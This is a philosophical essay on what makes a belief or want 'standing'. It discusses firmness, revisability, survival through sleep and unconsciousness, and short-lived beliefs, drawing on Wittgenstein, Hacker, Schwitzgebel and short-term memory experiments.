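A state may be firm or weak whether it lasts a long time or a short one:

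| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | A woman has believed for forty years that her brother's name is Thomas. It would take extraordinary evidence to persuade her otherwise. | An accountant adds up a column three times and is sure that the total is 4,160. Two minutes later she falls on the stairs, and the concussion wipes out her memory of the past hour. |
| Weak | A man once heard someone call his neighbour Martin. He would drop the belief if anyone told him the name was Mark, but for twenty years nobody does. | A passer-by tells a tourist that the museum shuts at five. She believes it for a minute, until she sees "5.30" on a sign. |

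How long a state lasts depends partly on how firm it is and partly on what happens to it. A weakly held belief that is never challenged may outlast a firmer one that is challenged often. A belief's age is therefore evidence that it is firm only if it has survived challenges.

The accountant's belief would not meet any minimum duration longer than two minutes. Yet as she walked to the stairs thinking about lunch, she was certain of the total, and if a colleague had given a different figure, she would have told him to check his sums. The concussion doesn't show that her belief was weak, because a concussion can destroy a firmly held belief too.

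The man's belief about his neighbour is a problem for the firmness requirement. Every December he writes "Martin" on a card, and at any time of year he would give that name to a delivery driver who asked. His belief explains and connects what he does over twenty years, which was the best reason for wanting standing states to last. He need not feel any doubt, as he might if he were only guessing. People often take something for granted because they have never had a reason to question it, and then drop it as soon as someone corrects them.

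The tourist's belief is weak and short-lived. While she stops to photograph a fountain, she isn't thinking about the museum, but she would object if a friend suggested having coffee until quarter past five. On Lewis's analysis of dispositions, she has this disposition to object as long as its basis is present, and a basis can be present even if it is easy to remove.

Beliefs may still need some firmness. The man with the dental appointment changes his mind whenever another day occurs to him, and he seems to have no opinion at all. The tourist's belief survives the thought that the museum might shut at six. Surviving such a thought is a much lower standard than the one Aristotle sets for settled states.

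### Whether beliefs ought to yield to evidence

Requiring standing beliefs to be very firm would also conflict with the idea that beliefs should give way to good evidence. If resistance to change made a state standing, the beliefs of someone who ignored all proof that he was wrong would easily qualify. Helton argues in *The Revisability View of Belief* that a state is a belief only if it can be rationally revised in response to any available and sufficiently strong evidence that conflicts with it. A state has this capacity if there is some possible situation, with the person's psychological mechanisms unchanged, in which such evidence leads the person to revise it.

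A rational revision has to respond to the evidence, go in the direction the evidence supports, and come about in a suitable way. In one of Helton's examples, someone who believes there are no extraterrestrials reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. If she falls off her chair in shock and the blow to her head destroys the belief, she hasn't revised it rationally.

Helton's argument has three steps:

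1. If sufficiently strong, available evidence conflicts with a person's belief, she ought to revise it, although other evidence may outweigh this obligation.
2. If she ought to revise it in response to that evidence, she is capable of doing so.
3. If she is capable of revising it, the belief is capable of revision.

The second step is the most open to doubt. Helton discusses a case from Sharon Ryan in which a man cannot give up at will his belief that a kleptomaniac friend is innocent, despite conclusive evidence that she is guilty. It seems he still ought to give it up. Helton replies that the capacity she means need not be voluntary. If the belief would remain even after he had lost his affection for the friend and spent years considering the evidence, she finds it unclear in what sense he ought to revise it. An opponent could answer that such complete insensitivity to evidence is an extreme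 form of irrationality and doesn't excuse him. But this opponent still thinks that people ought to revise their beliefs when there is good evidence against them, and so has no reason to count resistance to such evidence in a state's favour.

Stubborn beliefs can meet Helton's condition, because something may mask the capacity for revision without removing it. A parent may go on believing that her child didn't steal cigarettes only because giving up the belief would be too painful. Helton also cites experiments by Schwind and colleagues on drugs that improve mental or physical abilities. When participants could choose an argument to read, they tended to choose one that supported their view, and their views hardly changed. When the experimenters encouraged them to read an opposing argument, they moderated their views. Helton does exclude what she calls *idées fixes*, states that someone forms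 on good evidence but could never revise afterwards.

A defender of firmness can reply that a belief can be hard but not impossible to dislodge. Helton's condition applies only to evidence strong enough to rationally require revision. A belief can survive weak evidence, distraction and a bad mood, and still be given up when disproved. Nadia's belief that her keys are at the office or the gym is like this. If the bus company found the keys, the belief's probability would fall to zero. If she learned only that they weren't at the office, it would fall from 0.80 to 0.64. Helton counts a justified loss of strength as rational revision, so Nadia could revise the belief in this way and still have it.

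Responding to evidence may even make beliefs steadier. Loeb describes a person who has little confidence in something she remembers from long ago. If she considers her good evidence that her long-term memory is highly accurate, her confidence ought to rise. Loeb also points out that when people ignore readily available evidence, that evidence could later upset their beliefs.

This reply makes firmness compatible with rationality, but it doesn't show that standing beliefs must last. Price's motorist rightly gave up his belief about the water within a second or two, because he could see that it was false. If the mirage had lasted another mile, the same belief would have lasted longer without being any firmer. Helton means her condition to cover all believers, including machines, so a language model's stated beliefs would not fail it merely because they changed over a long context.

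Her condition covers occurrent beliefs as well as standing ones. A driver who is consciously thinking that the road is clear believes this only if strong evidence could change her mind, and the same is true when she goes back to thinking about her holiday. Hume's point about fixing an idea also applies in both situations, since the man with the dental appointment has no opinion about the day even while he is trying to remember it. So firmness can't be what makes a belief standing, though some firmness may be part of what makes a state a belief.

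## Inattention, sleep and unconsciousness

A belief that would give way to the slightest contrary evidence can still last through the night, because a person gets no evidence against it while asleep. So the claim that standing states must survive interruptions needs to be tested separately from the claim that they must resist contrary evidence. The interruptions range from a change of topic, which takes a belief out of mind for a few seconds, to a coma, which may put everything out of mind for months.

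### Breaks in consciousness

Wittgenstein discusses this in section 45 of the second volume of his *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. According to Morelli's *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities* (2018), he held that neither a break in consciousness nor a lack of attention interrupts a disposition, and that this is not a causal observation. A causal observation might be that the sleeping brain keeps most of what a person learned that day, which could have turned out to be false. Wittgenstein was talking about what counts as an interruption. If a man who believes that the bank shuts at four stops thinking about it to answer the telephone, nobody would say that he had stopped believing it. Something might still destroy the belief while he is on the telephone or asleep, and whether it does is a causal question.

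Morelli connects the remark with the fact that people say they have had toothache since yesterday, but not that they have been continuously understanding something since last night. Hacker makes a similar point about belief in *Of the Ontology of Belief*. Someone who has believed something for twenty years has not believed it intermittently, with a gap every night, and Hacker thinks it is no better to say that he has believed it continuously. For Hacker, an intermittent belief is one that a person holds, gives up, and later becomes convinced of again. He agrees with Wittgenstein that only a period of not believing would interrupt a belief.

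Moods can be interrupted in the ordinary sense. In Hacker's example, a friend's visit relieves someone's anxiety, which returns when the friend leaves. Wittgenstein suggested a related test in *Zettel*. *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena* (Mole 2018) explains that a spot check can show whether a state of consciousness is still going on, but not whether a disposition is. The usual way to check on a belief is to ask about it, and the question brings the belief to mind. The evidence that someone believed something while asleep therefore comes mostly from what she says and does after waking.

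Another case from *Zettel* suggests that inattention and sleep may affect a state differently. A man whistles cheerfully because he hopes that a friend will come today. He isn't thinking of the friend, but it would be wrong to say that he stopped hoping when he started whistling. Mole doubts that Wittgenstein regarded hope as a disposition. On Mole's reading, hoping consists in doing various things in a cheerful, forward-looking way, and the whistling may be one of them. Hope could then outlast a lapse of attention but not dreamless sleep, in which a man does nothing cheerfully. This account would be much less plausible for belief, because people believe countless things that don't affect how they are doing anything at the moment.

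On Crane and Farkas's view, losing consciousness is no particular reason for a belief to end, because standing states are mainly or wholly unconscious already. They also think a belief is a condition of the person, not a process with earlier and later parts, so sleep does not interrupt it as it might interrupt a process.

The philosopher Brie Gertler has discussed a contrary view, on which only occurrent states are mental. On this view, someone in dreamless sleep has no mental states, and a waking person's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is part of her mind only while it is active. One attraction of the view is that it limits what counts as mental. If an inactive belief is mental because of what it disposes someone to do, an address in a notebook that a forgetful man always carries might be mental for the same reason.

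Someone who holds the occurrent-only view can still say that a sleeper believes that 2 + 2 = 4, while denying that believing it is a mental state. Hacker similarly denies that belief is a mental state, because he reserves that term for states of consciousness. He doesn't think belief is a disposition either, yet he insists that people do not stop believing things when they fall asleep or lose consciousness.

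### Losing a belief and being unable to show it

A change of topic usually leaves a person's beliefs in place and able to come back to mind, but occasionally it destroys one. In Mole's example, Smith knows Jones's telephone number from the time she looks it up until an announcement of the lottery numbers displaces it. If she could recall the number later without help, the announcement would only have kept her from thinking of it, but if she has to look it up again, she has probably lost it.

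Blocked recall is harder to classify. In a story based on one by Colin Radford, Kate has studied hard for a history exam, and the last question asks when Queen Elizabeth died. She recited the date to a friend a few hours ago, but when the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She correctly writes "1603", but thinks she is guessing. When Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel gave the story to two groups of people, 87% of one group said Kate knew the date, but only 37% of the other group said she believed it.

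In *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) suspected that many of these people had taken "believe" to mean consciously endorsing a thought, which Kate couldn't do. They asked each of their own participants about both knowledge and belief, in varying order, and gave different groups different versions of the belief question.

| Version of the question about belief | Most common answer | Of those who said Kate knew, share who said she believed |
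|---|---|---|
| Whether she believed it, with no explanation | She knew but did not believe (just over 50%) | 36% |
| Whether she still believed it, in the sense of holding the information even if she could not access it | She knew and believed (61%) | 76% |
| Whether she believed it, after a question about a sleeping classmate | She knew and believed (47%) | 72% |
| Whether she was disposed to believe it | She knew and believed (55%) | 69% |

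The groups were small. In the version with no explanation, only 28 people said that Kate knew the date. The explanation in the next version may also have given "believe" a special meaning in that context, a worry that the philosopher Joshua Knobe raised with Rose and Schaffer.

The version with the classmate avoids this problem and also directly concerns sleep. Dave has studied with Kate but sleeps through his alarm and misses the exam. When asked whether Dave, despite being asleep, believed that the queen died in 1603, 83% of participants said yes. In a companion story about a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps, 89% said that a friend who had dozed off still believed that only water would come out of the tap. The phrase "despite being asleep" may have led participants to think that yes was a sensible answer. But if people ordinarily thought that belief ended when someone fell asleep,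 more of them would probably have said no.

Rose and Schaffer conclude that panic masks Kate's belief, as careful packing masks the fragility of a glass. The date is still in her memory, it presumably leads her to write "1603", and she will probably recall it later that day. The panic is in Kate, whereas packing is outside the glass, but on their account the panic blocks only the route from her stored beliefs to consciousness and leaves the beliefs intact.

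Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think that knowing requires only the capacity to access the information, while believing also requires a tendency to use it consistently. Kate could then know the date without believing it. But if the panic had ended her belief, she would start believing again in the corridor without having learned anything or changed her mind. L. Jonathan Cohen suggested in 1966 that people who deny that Kate believes are judging by her behaviour at that moment and not over a longer span. The longer span is the better guide to a standing belief, since what a person does in one bad minute may show very little of what she believes.

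Dreamless sleep prevents a person from expressing any of their beliefs, but waking them is enough to end this. Dave can answer a question about Queen Elizabeth once someone shakes him awake. A patient under general anaesthesia can't be woken by a question. The simple conditional analysis implies that during the operation she has no disposition to give her address, because she would not give it if asked. Lewis's analysis doesn't help, because it protects dispositions whose basis would vanish when tested, whereas the patient's memory of her address remains and the drug prevents it from having its usual effect.

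Someone who thinks the patient still believes she lives in Mill Lane can treat the drug as a mask or include being awake in the stimulus. On the second option, the conditional is that she would give the address if she were awake, with her memory unchanged, and someone asked. Alston's conditionals already include background conditions such as wanting to please the boss. Similarly, a radio is still tuned to a station when it is off, even though it can't play anything until someone switches it on.

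An opponent might say that the belief ended when the drug took effect, and that the patient's memory produced a new belief with the same content when she woke. This is hard to refute, since both descriptions fit everything that happens in her brain. But it would mean that thousands of her beliefs ended and were replaced in an afternoon without her changing her mind about anything. We would also need another name for whatever persisted while she was unconscious, even though it would fill most of the role that philosophers give to a standing belief.

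A coma can involve brain damage, so whether a person keeps a belief through one depends on what the damage has done. Suppose Anna, Beth and Clara each believe that their brother lives in Leeds, and each falls into a coma after an accident. Anna keeps the belief, and when she wakes ten days later she tells a nurse where he lives. Beth also wakes, but she can't answer the nurse because her injury destroyed the memory. She lost the belief in the accident, not when she failed to answer. Clara's memory is intact, but the parts of her brain that would wake her are damaged beyond repair.

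If Jenkins and Nolan are right that a thing can have a disposition it could never manifest, Clara may still have her belief even though she will never wake. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations can say that she does. It is less clear whether she does on a view like Schwitzgebel's, which identifies belief with a whole pattern of dispositions. Panic kept Kate from recalling one date for a minute, whereas Clara can't do, say or feel anything that would manifest her belief.

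### Three strengths of the survival requirement

The survival requirement has three versions:

- Actual survival: the state did last through an interruption.
- Hypothetical survival: the state would last through an interruption if one came.
- Reactivation: the person could bring the state back to mind, or back into use, after an interruption.

Each version of the requirement also depends on which interruption it concerns. The requirement that a belief actually survive sleep is the easiest to refute. Suppose that at nine o'clock a neighbour tells Tomas that the bridge is closed, and they go on to talk about the neighbour's roses. At three minutes past, Tomas is thinking only about roses, but if his wife rang to ask the way, he would tell her to avoid the bridge. At five past, he dies suddenly. He had the belief while he wasn't thinking about it, and it would be absurd to deny this just because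 he didn't sleep before he died.

A defender of actual survival could compare a standing belief to the winning goal in a football match. Mole uses this example to show that some events can't be recognised as what they are until later, because what they are depends on what happens afterwards. But the neighbour could tell at three minutes past nine that Tomas believed the bridge was closed, and Tomas's death gave the neighbour no reason to withdraw that judgement.

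Whether some mental concepts apply may depend on what happens later. Wittgenstein remarked that people put love to the test but not pain, and that nobody says a pain wasn't true pain because it went off so quickly. Mole takes him to mean that love, like other emotions, essentially has a course over time. So a friend might reasonably say that an infatuation wasn't love because it was over by the weekend, but it would be strange to deny that Tomas believed the bridge was closed on the grounds that he died soon after.

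Hypothetical survival gives a better result for Tomas if his belief would have lasted the night, but some beliefs would not. The sleep researcher James Wyatt and colleagues reported in 1994 that people often forgot items they had heard shortly before falling asleep. Someone who hears the word "river" in such an experiment will normally believe that she has just heard it, even if she believes nothing about rivers.

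An everyday case is easier to judge. Ella is in bed when her husband says the plumber is coming at eight. She says "Good", thinks about her holiday for two minutes, and falls asleep. In the morning she has no idea that a plumber is coming. But she believed it during those two minutes. If her husband had said then that he was going to have a long bath at eight, she would have reminded him about the plumber.

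It is less clear whether the belief ended, and if so, when. If Ella could have repeated the news when woken after a few seconds of sleep but not after an hour, she lost the belief while asleep. If a hint in the morning reminded her of the news, she had kept the belief and, like Kate, was merely unable to recall it. Either way, her failure to remember the news at breakfast doesn't show that she lacked the belief at bedtime.

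If the finding also holds for daytime naps, requiring hypothetical survival of sleep would bring back a minimum duration. Suppose Ella had heard about the plumber at noon. She would have remembered it the next day, but she might well have forgotten it if she had dozed off two minutes later. The same would be true of almost anything she had just learned. Since hypothetical survival concerns what would happen if the person fell asleep now, many new beliefs would not count as standing for their first few minutes, and Tomas's belief might have been too new to qualify.

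A defender could reply that the belief only has to be able to survive sleep at the usual hour. Ella's belief would then be standing if she heard the news at noon but not if she heard it at bedtime, even if it would lead her to say and do exactly the same things for the next two minutes in both cases.

Reactivation is less demanding, because "could" allows for some bad luck. It needs two qualifications, one of which is that the person must recover the belief from what she retained. If Ella's husband tells her about the plumber again at breakfast, she acquires a new belief with the same content rather than reactivating the old one.

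The other concerns time. Mole discusses a case of Wittgenstein's in which a man can do a calculation only while his pulse stays above a certain level. Suppose the calculation takes 90 seconds, and his pulse will fall below that level at noon. At one minute to noon, he could have been in the middle of the calculation if he had started earlier, but he no longer has time to start and finish it. Mole therefore distinguishes what someone could now have been doing from what he could now do. In the last second of his life, Tomas could have been telling his wife about the bridge, but he could not have begun and finished telling her. If reactivation required him to have time to finish, his belief would have ended slightly before he died. It is more sensible to require only that he had what he needed, apart from time, to bring the belief back.

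### Why inattention matters more than sleep

If a person forms a belief by consciously thinking about something, it can become idle only if it lasts when she turns to something else. Surviving inattention is therefore close to being part of the definition of a standing belief. The man who kept repeating his fourteen-digit number has nothing left when he stops, so there is no time at which he has the belief and it is idle. (How long people can keep an item in short-term memory without attending to it is a matter for experiment.)

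The definition doesn't mention sleep. A woman who never sleeps, but is otherwise like everyone else, could believe that her sister lives in Oslo, seldom think about it, and book the right flight every Christmas. We could decide whether she believed this in July without knowing how a night's sleep would affect her memory. People who do sleep need many of their beliefs to last until morning to carry out a plan that takes two days, but a belief about which shop is still open can be useful for just an hour.

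Sleep might still seem to be the better test. While a person is awake, a belief that she isn't attending to may be at work in the background, as the driver's belief about the speed camera was. If a belief lasts through dreamless sleep, it is much clearer that nothing she was doing kept it going. But this makes sleep good evidence that a belief can exist while idle, and there may be other evidence. Tomas's belief about the bridge had no part in his conversation about roses, and his answer to his wife would have been evidence enough that he had it. (The same goes for wants, such as Dave's wish to pass the exam.)

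The driver's case also shows that a belief can be active without being attended to. If occurrent states are those that are functionally engaged, her belief about the camera is occurrent as she brakes. To be standing, it must still be there after she has passed the camera and it has stopped affecting what she does. Some standing beliefs, however, may not have been active at all. A man absorbed in a novel may take in that the rain has stopped without ever attending to the fact, and for the next ten minutes it makes no difference to anything he thinks or does. If he would leave his umbrella behind on going out, he believes that the rain has stopped, though this belief may not yet have been active.

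## Human beliefs that last seconds or minutes

Many human beliefs are useful only for a short time and don't last much longer. Suppose Omar puts a cup of tea on the floor behind the left leg of his armchair, out of sight, and reads for three minutes without thinking about the cup. If the doorbell rang, he would get up on the right-hand side. If his niece ran towards the chair, he would warn her, and if he reached down and felt only carpet, he would be surprised. After the three minutes, he finishes the tea and takes the cup to the kitchen.

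We can test a short-lived state like this by asking whether it would have guided what the person inferred or did if the occasion had come up while they still had it but weren't thinking about it. Omar's belief about the cup passes easily, and would have guided him in several ways.

Other cases are less clear. A driver sees in her mirror that the right-hand lane is free, and then spends three seconds reading a road sign. If the car in front braked hard during those three seconds, she would swerve to the right, so her belief passes the test. But if she had time, she would probably look again before changing lanes, because she knows that the lane may not stay free for long. Brief beliefs are often about things that change quickly, so a sensible person relies on them less as time passes.

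### A telephone number and a stopwatch

Mole explains section 82 of *Zettel* with the case of Smith, who looked up a telephone number and knew it until a lottery announcement displaced it from memory. In that section, Wittgenstein describes a language-game in which people "determine how long an impression lasts by means of a stop-watch", and adds that nobody could measure how long knowledge, ability or understanding lasts in this way.

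Mole thinks it would be implausible to say that knowledge has no duration, as the remark might seem to imply. We can date knowledge even if we can't time it with a stopwatch. For example, we can say when Smith's knowledge of the number began and ended, and that she understood the scoring of one-day cricket from when she studied the rules until they changed.

Mole considers several explanations for why knowledge is harder to time than an impression. "Knowledge" is a vague word, but so is "impression", so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Whether a state is knowledge may depend partly on later events or other facts outside it, in which case nobody could be sure at the time when to start timing it. Knowledge may also be hard to time because it is a disposition, and a disposition can be present when nothing is happening.

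The last explanation fits Smith's case well. Someone timing a ringing in her ears can start a stopwatch when she notices the sound and stop it when the sound stops. Smith may have nothing comparable to notice while she looks for her phone. If she checks whether she still knows the number, she brings it to mind and may make the knowledge last longer. She can only work out the duration afterwards. If she closed the directory ten seconds after 6.30 and the announcement made her forget the number at 6.31, she knew it for about 50 seconds. That would be precise enough to compare with a proposed minimum duration, so Wittgenstein's remark neither supports nor rules out such a minimum.

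Whether Smith's belief about the number passes the test depends on what she does before the announcement. If she repeats the number under her breath the whole time, the number is never out of her mind, so the belief fails. If she spends a few seconds wondering whether her battery is flat but could still dial correctly, the belief is idle during those seconds and passes.

### How quickly people forget three letters

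Peterson and Peterson (1959), in *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items*, measured how long people could remember letters while doing another task. An experimenter spelled out three consonants, such as CHJ, to a student and immediately said a three-digit number. The student then counted backwards from the number in threes or fours, in time with a metronome, to make it hard to rehearse the letters. After 3 to 18 seconds a red light came on, and the student tried to say the letters. Each of the 24 students did this eight times at each of six delays.

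Students recalled the letters correctly on about 67% of trials when the delay was 3 or 6 seconds, but on only about 11% when it was 15 or 18 seconds. Peterson and Peterson also fitted a curve to the correct answers that students gave within 2.83 seconds of the light. On this curve, the chance of such an answer starts at 89% and halves about every four seconds of counting.

In a second experiment, 24 students repeated the letters aloud until the experimenter gave them the number. The table shows how often they recalled the letters.

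| Time for repeating the letters aloud | After 3 seconds of counting | After 9 seconds | After 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 14% |
| 1 second | 68% | 34% | 21% |
| 3 seconds | 80% | 48% | 34% |

The students remembered the letters better at every delay on trials that gave them three seconds to repeat them than on trials that gave them less time or none. This counted against the psychologist John Brown's suggestion that repetition might only delay the start of forgetting. If that were so, the students should have forgotten at the same rate once they stopped repeating the letters, however long they had repeated them. Peterson and Peterson concluded that what a person retains after such a brief presentation is better described as the result of learning than as a trace of the stimulus.

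The red light prompted students to use their belief about what the letters were. When a student answered correctly after 18 seconds, the belief had probably been idle for most of that time before guiding his answer, though some students may have rehearsed the letters between numbers. So a belief can pass the test even if it lasts less than half a minute.

Muter (1980) argued that people forget much faster when they don't expect to need something after a distraction, as when they look up a telephone number to dial it at once. Peterson and Peterson's students knew they would have to recall the letters after counting. Muter's participants usually saw three letters for one second and repeated them after an idle pause of up to two seconds, and they were right at least 94% of the time. In one experiment he told them they would have to recall letters after a distracting task on less than 2% of trials.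 When this happened, they could rarely recall all three letters after even two seconds of reading words aloud. One participant remembered almost everything, and later said he had been trying to find meaningful associations for the letters. When Muter tested another group after a distraction on 92% of trials, their results were much closer to those of earlier studies.

If Smith looked up the number only to dial it, she might therefore have forgotten it within two seconds of starting to think about her battery, well before the lottery announcement. Her belief about the number would then have been idle only briefly. Omar's belief about the cup would probably last longer, since it is a single meaningful fact about a familiar room.

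### Items kept in reserve

People use working memory to keep a few things available for a task. In *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016) studied what happens to an item in working memory when a person attends to something else. Participants saw two items, such as a face and a pattern of moving dots. A cue then showed which item the first test would be about. Participants could stop attending to the other item but still had to remember it, because a second cue might select it for a later test.

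Earlier brain-imaging studies had found that detectable activity representing the unattended item fell to baseline. Rose and colleagues used an electromagnetic coil to send a single pulse into the brain while recording its electrical activity. They could identify the category of the unattended item from the brain's response. Rose told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that it was "as if it was brought back into focal attention". The pulse also made participants more likely to mistake the unattended item for the one they were supposed to match.

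These effects occurred only while the participant might still need the item. Rose and colleagues took their results to support a synaptic theory, on which changes in the connections between brain cells can preserve an item without the cells staying active. The main alternative was that the item had moved into long-term memory, but they didn't expect the pulse to reveal an item stored there.

Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, pointed out a problem with this experiment. By the time an item became irrelevant, more time had passed since the participant saw it, and the participant had done more with the items. Fulvio and Postle therefore added a task with only one cue and one test, so that the uncued item became irrelevant as soon as the cue appeared. In both tasks, the pulse came two to three seconds after the first cue.

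Fulvio and Postle tested whether the pulse increased mistakes involving the uncued item in 12 participants. When participants might still need the item, the data were 3.4 times as likely if the pulse increased these mistakes as if it had no effect, which is only moderate evidence. When they would not need the item again, the data were about eight times as likely if the pulse had no effect. Elapsed time therefore doesn't seem to explain the original result.

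Fulvio and Postle conclude that people can remove an item from working memory as soon as it becomes irrelevant. If so, some of these short-lived beliefs last only about as long as the person needs them. But Fulvio and Postle also mention a study in which a pulse between trials strengthened the influence of the previous trial, so people may not always remove items they no longer need.

It is also uncertain whether unattended items involve no activity. Fulvio and Postle cite several later studies that found active neural traces of them. The recordings in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* are consistent with the synaptic theory, since memory items became active again after a period of silence. But that paper also mentions other ways the brain might maintain an item, including firing patterns that change over time.

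How the brain keeps an unattended item could matter for Bartlett's account, on which a marked fluctuation in a state's neural properties makes that state occurrent. If the brain uses such fluctuations to keep the item, the item would be occurrent even while the participant isn't using it. It would still pass the test, because the participant could use it when the second cue required it.

Moore and his co-author George Botterill argue that some beliefs have image-like content, since otherwise people couldn't recognise familiar faces. On their view, remembering a face for a few seconds could involve a belief, because the participant could believe that the face looked a certain way without being able to describe it. She would presumably also believe that one of the two items was a face, which is easy to put into words.

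### Dense amnesia

In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could still hold a conversation and repeat a short string of digits, but he formed hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner described how he once kept the number 584 in mind for about fifteen minutes by constantly working through sums that led back to it. Soon after he turned to something else, he had forgotten both the number and that anyone had asked him to remember it.

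His belief about the number lasted far longer than the beliefs of Peterson and Peterson's students about their letters, but it seems to fail the test because he could no longer use it once it was out of mind. It lasted only while he kept working on it. A student who counted backwards for nine seconds and then said "CHJ" could still be guided by her belief after a period of not thinking about it.

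People with dense amnesia may still form new standing beliefs. Suppose a visitor tells such a patient that the chair by the window is wet. The patient spends ten seconds finishing a story about his schooldays, then looks for somewhere to sit. If he avoids the chair because of what the visitor told him, his belief lasted while he was thinking about school, and it was a standing belief even if he loses it a moment later. If he sits in the wet chair, he may have lost the belief or merely failed to use it. A reminder such as "What did I say about the chairs?" might help to show which.

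The British musician Clive Wearing developed even more severe amnesia after an infection damaged his brain in 1985. He wrote repeatedly in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and often crossed out earlier entries that made the same claim. Conviction evidently led him to write this, and "belief" seems the right word for it. But this doesn't show that one belief lasted from one entry to the next. Each entry was about a different moment, and he may have reached the same conclusion afresh each time because he couldn't remember having been awake before.

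### Beliefs that fade

Most people forget things more gradually, and it can be hard to say when a fading belief ends. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) describes forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. Shortly after moving out, he could say it easily. Later he needed effort to recall it and sometimes couldn't, and by the time he was writing he needed a prompt. He expected that he might eventually only be able to pick the number out from a list, and might later lose that ability too.

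Schwitzgebel identifies belief with fitting a pattern of dispositions, so he holds that he fits the pattern less and less well as he forgets the number. For part of that time he is in what he calls an in-between state, when it isn't quite right to say either that he has the belief or that he lacks it. This differs from a steady loss of confidence, because he might be completely sure of the number with one prompt and have no idea what it is without it. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) says that there was no precise moment at which he lost his belief about a surname that he gradually forgot after college.

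How we should describe an in-between state depends partly on why we are asking. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. We can say that she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she understands that Europeans landed there.

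A belief might also fade gradually over several seconds. After nine seconds of counting, a student might be unable to say "CHJ" but still recognise it on a list, or she might remember only the C. If her memory faded between the sixth second and the fourteenth, there may be no definite answer to whether her belief lasted ten seconds. Peterson and Peterson's results don't establish that memories fade gradually, since average recall could fall smoothly even if each memory vanished all at once, but at different times on different trials. Many brief beliefs end abruptly, including the driver's if she looks up from the road sign and sees a van in the lane.

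Moore and Botterill think that the difficulty in Schwitzgebel's example of the fading surname is one of access. If effort or a hint can bring the name back, it is still stored in the brain, and so the belief remains. On this view, a student who can recognise "CHJ" but can't recall it still believes that those were the letters. Her belief might last several seconds longer than a recall test would suggest. The view is harder to apply to a student who remembers the C but couldn't recover the other letters with any prompt, because she seems to have lost part of what she stored.

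### Judgements and short-term traces

A critic could accept all this evidence and still deny that people have beliefs lasting only seconds or minutes. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, distinguishes beliefs from passing judgements, much as Crane and Farkas do, and suggests that believing is "not an event of short duration". A critic might therefore say that the person in each brief case makes a judgement that leaves a short-term memory trace but no belief.

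Schwitzgebel's example of a forgetful driver shows why a judgement may not be enough for belief. Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month, and he immediately realises that he will have to go another way. But on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge as usual. He fails to allow extra time for the journey, and doesn't notice that the new route passes the dry cleaner's. His judgement has little effect on much of what he does, and Schwitzgebel treats this as another in-between case.

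The critic's view works well for some of the brief cases:

- **Rehearsed numbers.** If Smith repeats the telephone number until she loses it, there is only a series of conscious thoughts. The same is true of Molaison and the number 584.
- **Letters and other laboratory items.** The participants could do little with these except repeat or recognise them. It may be enough to say that they had a short-term trace, though they could also have answered simple questions, such as whether any of the letters was a vowel.

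The view doesn't fit the case of Omar's cup. He may have judged where the cup was when he put it down, but he wasn't making that judgement two minutes later, when he would have warned his niece about it. A memory trace may well explain why he would have warned her. But memory traces also help to explain beliefs that last for decades, so having one doesn't show that Omar had no belief.

The critic would need an argument to show that only traces in long-term memory can support beliefs, and even that claim might not exclude short-lived beliefs. Muter suspected that participants who expected a test after a distraction were more likely to form a long-term kind of trace, even of letters they remembered for only a few seconds. So a state may be short-lived without depending only on short-term memory.

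Storing a claim in memory may not be enough for believing it. Schwitzgebel describes Eric Mandelbaum's view that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it as obviously false, because her mind has stored the claim and it has begun to affect her thinking. But she wouldn't keep her dog out of the rain to stop it from falling apart, or be surprised when it came home intact. Most people would say she never believed the claim, however long it stayed in her memory.

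A better version of the critic's view would require a belief to affect a person in a wide enough range of situations. This would explain why Ben's judgement falls short and why it is doubtful that the students had beliefs about their letters. Omar's belief would still qualify even though it lasted only three minutes, because it would affect how he got up, what he said to his niece and what surprised him.

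Schwitzgebel's argument that believing isn't a short event doesn't exclude Omar's belief either. He points out that a runner stops running at the end of her workout, but a man who believes that New York may not exist in 200 years doesn't stop believing it when he thinks about something else. Omar, too, still believes that the cup is behind the chair when he starts to read and thinks about something else.

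Schwitzgebel also distinguishes habits from what he calls pronenesses. Someone has a habit of reading the Bible only if he has done so on several occasions, but a vase can be fragile even if it never breaks. If beliefs were habits, Omar might not be able to form one in three minutes. But he believes that the cup is behind the chair even if the bell doesn't ring and his niece stays in the garden, so in this respect his belief is more like the vase's fragility.

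## Passing wants and interrupted goals

A want can be as brief as Omar's belief about his cup, and the same test applies to it, which is whether it would have guided the person if the occasion had come up while it was idle. The following three wants last for very different amounts of time.

Jo is queuing at a supermarket till when she notices a chocolate bar and wants it. Her phone buzzes, she looks down at a message, and the want is gone. If the cashier asked a second later whether she needed anything else, she would say no.

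Priya is getting up to fetch some sparkling water when her sister rings. For ten minutes they talk about her sister's new flat, and Priya doesn't think about the water. But if her son asked whether she wanted anything from the kitchen, she would ask him for it.

Leon has wanted to sail round Britain for forty years. He often goes weeks without thinking about it, though he once turned down a job that would have taken up his summers.

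Priya's want passes the test as clearly as Leon's. Jo's want fails because it ended as soon as she stopped attending to it, so it was never idle. It would have failed even if she had stared at the chocolate for ten minutes first.

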